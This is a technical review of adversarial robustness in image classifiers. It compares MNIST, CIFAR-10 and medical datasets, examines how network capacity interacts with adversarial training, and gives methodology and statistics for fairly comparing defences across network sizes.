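Most experiments on very small networks use MNIST, and most experiments on large ones use CIFAR-10. The two datasets are about equally easy for ordinary classifiers, and Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that the best clean accuracies differ by less than 3 points. Under attack, however, the networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the perturbation budget was much smaller on CIFAR-10.

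### A cheap solution for black and white pixels

With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black MNIST pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to no less than 0.7. Neither change would affect the output of a network that uses only whether each pixel is above 0.5.

Mądry and colleagues inspected their adversarially trained MNIST network and found that it had learned something close to this. Its first layer uses only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three has a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes the following for every pixel value x:

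$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

The output stays at zero until x exceeds β/α, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, a black pixel always gives 0, but a white pixel can still give anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Subtracting a second copy with a higher threshold removes that variation too:

$$\text{ReLU}(x-0.3)-\text{ReLU}(x-0.7)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x\le 0.3\\ 0.4 & \text{if } x\ge 0.7\end{cases}$$

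Two filters with one weight each can therefore cancel every allowed change to a pixel that started fully black or fully white. The trained network has three copies of the image, each thresholded at a different value, so its later layers could also cancel these changes. Only the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes remain vulnerable, since an attacker can move a pixel from 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.8.

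Thresholds alone do not make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. The later layers presumably also have to learn to tolerate the changes that get past the thresholds.

Thresholding doesn't work as a shortcut for photographs. If the pixel values in CIFAR-10 were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% of them would lie within 8/255 of any threshold, and an attacker could push all of those across it. Thresholding would also discard most of the shading and colour.

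A defence that scores well on MNIST may therefore do little more than help the network threshold the pixels. One such defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, and it would probably be much less effective on photographs. An MNIST result is also poor evidence of how much capacity a defence needs, because thresholding removes most of the perturbation and takes very few weights.

### Changing the pixels but keeping the pictures

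Ding and colleagues altered the pixel values of both datasets while keeping the images recognisable. They retrained the networks on each altered version and attacked the altered images, whereas when pixel rounding is used as a defence, the attacker perturbs the image before the rounding.

To smooth an MNIST digit, they replaced each pixel with the larger of its own value and the average over a small window. The strokes stay white but gain a grey halo, which grows with the window. On CIFAR-10 they did the opposite and pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1:

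$$\hat{x}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\text{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

At saturation level p = 2, the image does not change. At p = 8, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at p = ∞, every pixel is 0 or 1. The table shows results for two fixed-size networks, a WRN-28-4 and a LeNet with the same layout as Mądry and colleagues' main MNIST network.

| Version of the dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
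|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 80.3% | 79.7% |

Saturation at level 16 lowers an ordinary classifier's accuracy by 2 points and raises robust accuracy by 36 points. Failed attacks are unlikely to explain effects of this kind, because a similar effect appears in certified accuracy, which doesn't depend on attacks. Ding and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with a provably robust method at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and its certified accuracy was 97.0% on rounded MNIST and 62.3% on the original.

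Neither of the two explanations considered was enough. One is that a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker a much smaller volume to search. But letting the attack leave the valid range of pixel values lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points on rounded MNIST and by 0.3 points on fully saturated CIFAR-10.

The other explanation was that rounding moves images of different classes further apart. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of original and rounded MNIST until the average distance between classes matched that of digits smoothed over 5 pixels. With the distances matched, robust accuracy was 89.6% on the smoothed digits, 94.9% on the original and 98.5% on the rounded. Thresholding would account for this result, though they did not test it. After the contrast is reduced, the rounded pixels have values of about 0.1 and 0.9, and a budget of 0.3 is still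 too small to make them overlap.

### Width on the altered datasets

Ding and colleagues also varied the LeNet's width from one-eighth to four times its usual value. The table gives robust accuracy on test images after PGD training.

| Version of MNIST | Width 1/8 | Width 1/2 | Width 1 | Width 4 | Gain from 1/8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | 94.5% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 3.6 points |
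| Original | 87.1% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 8.0 points |
| Smoothed over 5 pixels | 66.2% | 85.1% | 89.6% | 88.4% | 23.4 points |
| Smoothed over 6 pixels | 59.3% | 80.2% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 28.3 points |
| Smoothed over 8 pixels | 71.7% | 80.3% | 83.1% | 83.8% | 11.4 points |

The same increase in width adds 4 points on one version of the digits and 28 on another. These individual gains are rough, because the narrowest network breaks the pattern by doing better than expected at the heaviest smoothing. On the original digits, increasing the width beyond half the usual amount brings no further gain.

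The narrowest LeNet has 4 and 8 filters, as did the network that collapsed in Kim and Wang's PGD training at the same budget. The LeNet here reached 87.1%, which is more evidence that collapse depends on the training as well as the size.

Ding and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks at three widths on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives robust accuracy on training images, then on test images.

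| Version of CIFAR-10 | Width 1/4 | Width 1 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.4% / 35.0% | 50.4% / 45.5% | 90.3% / 43.2% |
| Saturation level 4 | 44.9% / 46.1% | 77.4% / 60.4% | 99.7% / 64.0% |
| Saturation level 16 | 66.0% / 65.0% | 95.5% / 75.5% | 99.9% / 79.4% |

On the original photographs, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising with width, but on test images it stops improving after width 1. The widest network has enough capacity to fit the perturbed training set, so the plateau on test images looks like robust overfitting and doesn't establish the limit of what width can do on CIFAR-10. When the images are strongly saturated, going from width 1 to width 4 raises robust test accuracy by about 4 points instead of lowering it by 2.

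The two datasets also differ in how much additional training images help. Ding and colleagues trained on subsets ranging from 1,000 images to the full set. Robust accuracy stopped improving at about 27,000 images on MNIST but was still rising at the full 50,000 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result fits the large gains that others later got from generated images.

Fashion-MNIST behaves more like CIFAR-10 than like MNIST. PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 81.2% and gave 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues used an edge detector to reduce the same pictures to black and white outlines, clean accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 87.2%, and robust accuracy was 86.6%. The outlines were much easier to defend than the photographs, even though they were harder to classify. Fashion-MNIST is therefore more informative than MNIST for a quick test on small greyscale images.

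MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in their recognition task as well as their pixel values. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph at equal strength and trained networks to recognise either the digit or the object. On these matched images, the digit networks generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy under attack. This held for a LeNet, a ResNet-50 and a wide fully connected network, each trained 20 times. However, Kunhardt and colleagues used undefended networks and attacked them only with FGSM, so part of the difference could come from failed attacks.

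### How many features a layer encodes

If capacity matters only in relation to the task, a network's response to adversarial training should change when either its capacity or the task changes. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change inside the network in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. Superposition means that a layer encodes more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this overlap makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which case adversarial training should reduce it.

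To count features, Bereska and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. This is a second network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If feature i accounts for a share p_i of the total activation, the effective number of features is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one of them has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6.

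| Network | Dataset | What varied | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, fully connected | MNIST | 8 to 512 units | fell at 8 units, rose at 512 |
| One convolutional layer | MNIST | 8 to 64 filters | fell at 8 filters, rose at 64 |
| Deeper fully connected and convolutional networks | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 2, 3 or 10 classes | up to doubled with 2 classes, fell by up to 60% with 10 |
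| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 1/4 to 2 times the usual width | barely changed at 1/4, rose strongly at 2 |

Feature counts fell more on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. In the standard-width ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add features for defence when they have spare capacity and reduce them when they don't.

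Some of this evidence is weak. The ResNet-18 trend is based on four widths, and the results for fully connected networks are statistically weaker than those for convolutional ones. A few results contradict the pattern. For example, fully connected networks had fewer features for two classes than for three. The feature counts also depend on the autoencoder's size and settings, so they are useful only for comparing layers measured in the same way. Bereska and colleagues do not claim that a change in feature count causes a change in robustness.

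The study gives a plausible reason why findings about width differ between datasets. A convolutional layer with 64 filters may be large enough for MNIST but too small for a harder task, so we cannot predict from the filter count alone how a network will respond to adversarial training.

### Medical images

In medical imaging, the effect of network size even changes direction from one dataset to another. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained residual networks of four depths on chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), photographs of skin lesions (melanoma or not) and retinal scans (four classes). After adversarial training, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD were:

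| Network | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.0% / 82.1% | 88.1% / 82.4% | 78.1% / 47.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 88.3% / 74.1% | 89.6% / 74.5% | 71.0% / 62.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 84.9% / 73.0% | 88.0% / 80.0% | 62.8% / 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% / 61.1% | 89.6% / 74.9% | 88.7% / 68.0% |

The ResNet-8 scores 21 points higher than the ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and 21 points lower on retinal scans. Rodriguez and colleagues attacked about 150 images per class, which gives standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the random choice of test images cannot explain either difference.

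Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the highest clean accuracy tends to be the most robust. This is true on both chest X-rays and retinal scans, but the least robust network on each dataset has the second-highest clean accuracy.

Attack failure is an unlikely explanation for the chest X-ray results. The attack aimed at the class that the network considered least likely, which with two classes is the wrong class, and aiming at it avoids the zero-loss problem. With four classes, the least likely class is often a harder target than the runner-up, so the attack on retinal scans was probably weaker and may have favoured the ResNet-50. Still, a 21-point error would be surprising, since Lee and Chandrakasan's repaired attack made little difference to adversarially trained networks. Rodriguez and colleagues describe no transfer attack or gradient-free attack that could rule out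 such an error.

The training budgets are a more likely cause. The chest X-ray networks were trained at 3/255 and, assuming the same scale, attacked at 10/255. The retinal scan networks were trained at 10/255 and attacked at only 4/255. The chest X-ray test therefore measures how well robustness extends beyond the training budget, while the retinal scan test favors networks that can fit a demanding training task. On the retinal scans, the ResNet-50 kept far more clean accuracy than the other networks, as one would expect if they lacked capacity. But capacity alone doesn't explain the results, because the ResNet-8 kept more clean accuracy than the ResNet-20 and ResNet-32.

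Rodriguez and colleagues also tested undefended networks, including a plain network with five convolutional layers. On chest X-rays, under PGD with a budget of 1, the plain network scored 88.4% and the ResNet-50 scored 0.8%. They advise practitioners who cannot train against attacks to choose the smallest network with adequate clean accuracy. But the plain network is small only in depth. It uses 7×7 filters and doubles their number at each layer, so it has about 8.5 million weights, roughly 30 times as many as a standard-width ResNet-20. The result may favour shallow networks, but it is not good evidence for networks with few parameters.

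### Which findings carry over

Adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training on the same images. This is the finding that carries over best, as it holds on the original MNIST, on every smoothed version and on CIFAR-10. Even on the most heavily smoothed digits, the narrowest LeNet reached 98.4% clean accuracy with ordinary training, but only 71.7% robust accuracy after PGD training. The extra capacity needed depends on the images, and it nearly disappears on digits rounded to black and white.

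Gains from extra width shrink as networks grow, on every version of MNIST and on CIFAR-10, but the size at which they stop depends on the dataset. A LeNet at half width is enough for the original MNIST, whereas on CIFAR-10 Huang and colleagues still found small gains beyond 17 million parameters. Gains can also level off well before the architecture reaches its limit if there are too few training images.

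Trends among undefended networks transfer least well between datasets. Larger networks usually score higher on MNIST and CIFAR-10, partly because attacks fail on them, but the medical networks show the opposite order. A defence's gain on MNIST also does not predict its gain on photographs, because a network can reach high robust accuracy on MNIST with a handful of thresholds, an approach that does not work on photographs.

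## How to compare defences when capacity matters

To find out how a defence's gain depends on network size, a researcher has to vary both the defence and the size and keep everything else the same. The steps below assume a defence that changes training, with ordinary adversarial training as the baseline.

1. Choose at least three sizes from one architecture family, such as WRN-34-2, WRN-34-5 and WRN-34-10. Two sizes can show that the gain changes, but not whether it levels off.
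2. Train the baseline and the defence at every size on the same images. Repeat each training with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the images.
3. Tune both methods at every size. Give them the same number of trials and judge the trials on images held out from the training set.
4. Check every network for collapse. With ten classes, the signs are clean accuracy near 10%, a training loss stuck near 2.30 and one predicted class for almost every image. A collapsed network stays in the results, but with a label.
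5. Attack every network with AutoAttack and run extra tests that would expose a failed attack.
6. Report clean and robust accuracy for every combination of method and size, the gain at each size, and the interaction (the change in gain from the smallest size to the largest).

The extra tests in step 5 matter because an attack can fail more often at one network size than at another, as the corrected attacks on undefended networks showed. Robust accuracy should fall to about zero as the perturbation budget grows, and it should barely change when PGD gets ten times as many steps. Transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks should not lower accuracy more than PGD does. A defence that adds an unusual operation also needs to be tested with an attack adapted to it.

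*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that experiments with fixed computation on a few model sizes support only limited conclusions, because a larger attack budget could change the success rate drastically. The paper studies language models, but the warning applies equally to PGD with a fixed number of steps.

### What to hold equal

The simplest way to match capacity is to use the same network for both methods. This is impossible for many defences because they add components or need a different architecture. The researcher then has to choose what to match, and that choice determines which claim the result supports.

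| Held equal | Claim that a gain supports | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The defence makes better use of a model of a given size | Computation per image, training time |
| Computation per image | The defence is better at a given running cost | Parameters, training time |
| Training computation | The defence is the better way to spend a training budget | Network size, number of images |
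| Training images | The defence learns more from the same data | Network size, training time |

Ignoring parameter count can make a defence look considerably better than it is. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a line to results from many image models and found that attack success fell by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, largely regardless of the training method. On that line, a defence tested on a network twice the size of its baseline would look about 4 points better because of size alone. The tests used random perturbations, masks and corrupted images instead of searching for adversarial perturbations within a budget, so the 4-point figure can't be used to correct results from other kinds of test.

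Peng and colleagues cite a comparison by Bai and colleagues, who found a transformer and a ResNet about equally robust once the two had similar sizes and the ResNet used a smooth activation function. Matching the models in this way removed the advantage that transformers were thought to have over convolutional networks.

Defences trained for the same number of epochs can use different amounts of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an update with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary update, so each attack step adds about 0.8 of an ordinary update. An update with a one-step attack would then take about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary update, a fifth of what the 10-step attack needs. With the same total training computation, the one-step method could use a network about twice as wide. A faster method may therefore be less robust than a slower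 one on the same network but more robust at equal training computation, and both results would be correct.

Defences trained on the same data still need to be compared at several network sizes. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that adding generated images to the training data of certified networks eventually brought smaller improvements when network size was fixed. A test on one small network could therefore undervalue a defence that relies on extra images.

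### Early stopping and weight decay

The training recipe can change robust accuracy more than the defence or the network size does. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout. Under 10-step PGD, it peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. This 8.2-point drop is larger than the 6.5-point advantage of a WRN-70-16 over a ResNet-18 in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Rice et al. also found that further training of a published robust ImageNet model lowered its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

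The drop occurred at every width Rice and colleagues tried, so every network in a comparison needs early stopping. Using the test images to choose the best epoch would leak information about the test set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images instead, and the ResNet-18 they selected this way scored 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the epoch that did best on the test set.

Stopping every run at the same epoch can make a comparison unfair. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the best network appeared before epoch 90 of 400 when training used no generated images, but at the end of training when it used 20 million. With that much data, short runs left the network undertrained.

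Early stopping also let plain PGD training match TRADES. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network scored 57.7% under the attack used in the TRADES paper, which had reported 56.6% for TRADES. However, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* points out that the TRADES code already stopped early. TRADES also used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. *Bag of Tricks* retrained networks with each method at each weight decay and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255.

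| Network | Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES | Gain for TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 points |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 points |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 49.03% | 51.18% | 2.15 points |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 53.26% | 54.22% | 0.96 points |

TRADES scores higher whenever both methods use the same weight decay. If each method used the weight decay from its own source, TRADES would score 1.25 points lower on the WRN-34-10. If only TRADES used the better weight decay, it would score 5.11 points higher. Early stopping therefore probably doesn't fully explain the result of Rice and colleagues.

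A badly chosen weight decay can lower robust accuracy while barely changing clean accuracy. On the WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of PGD training from 46.43% to 52.19%, while clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. Doubling the width at the higher weight decay added only 1.1 points of robust accuracy. The 21 earlier methods that *Bag of Tricks* lists used three different values of weight decay, batches of 32 to 256 images and between 30 and 300 epochs, so a baseline score copied from an older paper was usually obtained with different training settings.

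Settings also interact with size. The TRADES penalty needs a larger weight on wider networks, and batch size can matter just as much. The following scores are for PGD training, tested with 10-step PGD:

| Batch size and learning rate | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 | Lead of the WRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 images, usual learning rate | 53.58% | 56.60% | 3.0 points |
| 512 images, usual learning rate | 50.69% | 50.17% | −0.5 points |
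| 512 images, learning rate four times as high | 53.36% | 55.49% | 2.1 points |

A researcher who used the second row would conclude that extra capacity does not help. Tuning on one network and copying the settings to the others can therefore create or hide an effect of network size.

Unequal tuning also gives the method with more trials an advantage through luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the 20 scores will on average be 0.56 points above the true value, so a defence with 20 trials would beat an equally good baseline with one trial by about half a point. Retraining with the chosen settings on new seeds, and reporting only those runs, removes this bias.

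### Nine defences and one undefended network

A study of several defences has to apply these rules to methods that differ in kind. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST against attackers who cannot see the weights. In the stronger attack, the attacker asks the defended model to label the training images, trains a substitute network on those labels and attacks the substitute. The score of defence i is

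$$A_i = D_i - V$$

where D_i is the defence's accuracy on the resulting images and V is the accuracy of an undefended network under the same kind of attack. This is the defence gain over an undefended baseline.

Mahmood and colleagues tested all nine defences against the same attackers and used the same base classifier for nearly all of them, a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 on Fashion-MNIST. They left out adversarial training because adding it to a defence would make it harder to tell where the security came from. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack by the strongest attacker.

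The subtraction doesn't control for a defence's total size. ADP combines three ResNet-56 networks, and the defence based on error-correcting codes uses four smaller networks of another design, yet both are compared with a single ResNet-56. Despite its extra parameters, ADP scored 11.2 points below the undefended network under one of the strongest attacks. The k-WTA defence ran in a different software framework, and Mahmood and colleagues attribute its slightly lower clean accuracy to that difference.

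The question of capacity arises most directly with ComDefend, which passes each image through a compression network and a reconstruction network before classification. It gained 8.8 points on average on Fashion-MNIST. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the added layers may explain part of the gain, since more complex networks can resist transferred attacks better. They ask why one would not simply use a ResNet with 164 or 1,001 layers, and leave the question open. Running the same attacks on undefended networks of several sizes would answer it. This comparison is informative because an undefended network keeps some accuracy under transferred attacks (25.9% under the one that hurt ADP), whereas direct attacks reduce its accuracy to about zero at any size.

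The gain also depends on V, because a defence can gain at most 100% minus V. When the attacker had only 1% of the training images, the undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 79.3% under the same method, so no defence could have gained more than 20.7 points. BUZz, which uses several classifiers and flags an image when they disagree, had the largest gain against the strongest attacker, 66.7 points. Its score under attack, 92.6%, is higher than its clean accuracy of 75.7% because flagging an adversarial image counts as a success, so D_i is not the same measure as robust accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues tested one base classifier per dataset and gave no error bars, so their results cannot show how any of the gains would change with the size of the classifier.

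### Error bars for a gain and for a change in gain

Two kinds of chance affect a robust accuracy: which images are in the test set, and which seed the training used. For n test images and a robust accuracy of p, the choice of images gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000 held-out images. An estimate from 1,000 images is precise enough to notice robust overfitting but not to choose between two similar settings.

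The effect of the seed is visible only across repeated trainings. Let s be the standard deviation between seeds and k the number of seeds for each combination of method and size. A gain is the difference between two averages, and an interaction involves four:

$$\text{SE(gain)}=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}},\qquad \text{SE(interaction)}=s\sqrt{\frac{4}{k}}$$

With s = 0.3 points and five seeds, the standard error is 0.19 points for a gain and 0.27 for an interaction. The 95% intervals are about ±0.44 and ±0.57 points. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a gain takes twice as many seeds.

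In the results above with a weight decay of 0.0005, the gain for TRADES falls from 1.64 points on the WRN-34-10 to 0.96 on the WRN-34-20, an interaction of −0.68. If each score comes from a single run and s is 0.3, the standard error of this interaction is 0.6, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

A standard deviation of 0.3 points is reasonable for many adversarially trained networks. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 five times on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points under PGD. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, ran each method three times and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points.

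Certified results can vary far more across seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and worst seeds. If these are percentage points, the measured gain of one method over another would have a standard error of 18 points with five seeds per method.

The ranking of two methods can reverse from one seed to another. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives an example from related work on making released models resist harmful fine-tuning. In the first seed, RepNoise had a harmful score of 15.7 and BECON had 27.5, where lower is better. In the other two seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6.

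### Pairing the images

Two networks tested on the same images tend to fail on the same difficult ones. A paired test uses this by looking only at the images on which they disagree. Take a constructed example with 10,000 test images under attack:

| | Baseline correct | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defence correct | 4,500 | 600 |
| Defence wrong | 500 | 4,400 |

The baseline scores 50% and the defence 51%. If the two networks had faced separate sets of images, the standard error of the 1-point gain would be √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 points, and the gain could be chance. With pairing, the 8,900 images on which the networks agree drop out:

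$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{600+500}}{10{,}000}=0.33\text{ points}$$

The gain is now three standard errors from zero. McNemar's test is the standard form of this calculation.

Pairing results by image also works for measuring an interaction between defence and capacity. For each image, the researcher scores every network 1 if it withstands the attack and 0 if it fails, then subtracts the defence's gain on the small network from its gain on the large one. The average of these differences over all images is the interaction, and their spread gives its standard error. With several seeds, the researcher should first average each image's scores over the seeds. Publishing the result for every image would let others run the same tests against a later defence.

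A paired test on one pair of networks compares only those two networks. The defended one may have done better because of its random seed, so a claim about the training method still requires repeated runs with different seeds.

### When only a small network is affordable

A researcher who tests a defence on one small network can claim that it raises robust accuracy by a measured amount on that network, with that training recipe. The researcher should also report the parameter count and the results of a tuned baseline that has not collapsed. The result is no evidence about the gain on a large network.

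Robust accuracy on the training images is easy to measure and helps show whether the network is too small. For example, the narrowest CIFAR-10 network of Ding and colleagues could not fit even its training images, while the widest fitted most of them. A defence that helps only networks too small to fit their training images may be making training easier, and a larger network may not need that help.

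The computation needed to train a network grows roughly with the square of its width, so a WRN-34-5 needs about a quarter of the computation of a WRN-34-10, and a WRN-34-2 about 4%. Adding both to an experiment on the WRN-34-10 therefore increases computation by about 29%, which weakens the usual objection that testing several sizes takes too much computation. With two methods and five seeds, three sizes require 30 training runs before any tuning. Based on Wu and colleagues' figures, one TRADES run on a WRN-34-10 takes about 32 GPU hours, so the ten runs at that width would take 320 hours and all 30 about 410. Five tuning trials for each method at each size would double the total. The smaller networks may save less time than these estimates suggest, since narrow networks often use a GPU less efficiently.

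A researcher with only enough compute for the WRN-34-2 can use the same arithmetic to add narrower versions with little extra compute, though some of them may collapse. Mapping the effects of network size, data and image quality together takes far more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues covered 232 combinations of eight network sizes and 29 training sets, but a paper that proposes one defence does not need such a map.

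Screening designs with faster methods further reduces the compute needed. Peng and colleagues trained more than 150 ImageNet models. To explore designs, they used one-step adversarial training, which takes under 13 hours for a ResNet-50, and attacked the models with 10-step PGD. They reserved multi-step training, 100-step PGD and AutoAttack for the final designs. However, a faster method can fail on a design that would otherwise work. One-step training produced a network with no robustness when the first layer had 3×3 or 5×5 filters, and multi-step training might have made it robust.

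Researchers can also tune with an attack that takes much less compute than AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling law with 40-step PGD, which gives scores about 1 point higher. AutoAttack is then necessary only for the final networks, provided the gap between the two attacks' scores is similar for both defences.

If the gain changes steadily with each doubling of width, most of the seeds should go to the smallest and largest networks, because a middle size adds almost nothing to the estimate of the trend. One or two runs at a middle size can still reveal a large departure from the trend. For a purifier, the researcher can download trained classifiers of several sizes and run only the attacks.

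If only two runs on a large network are possible, one of them should be the baseline. With a standard deviation between runs of s = 0.3 points, the gain from a single pair of runs has a standard error of 0.42 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 5-point gain from a 1-point gain.
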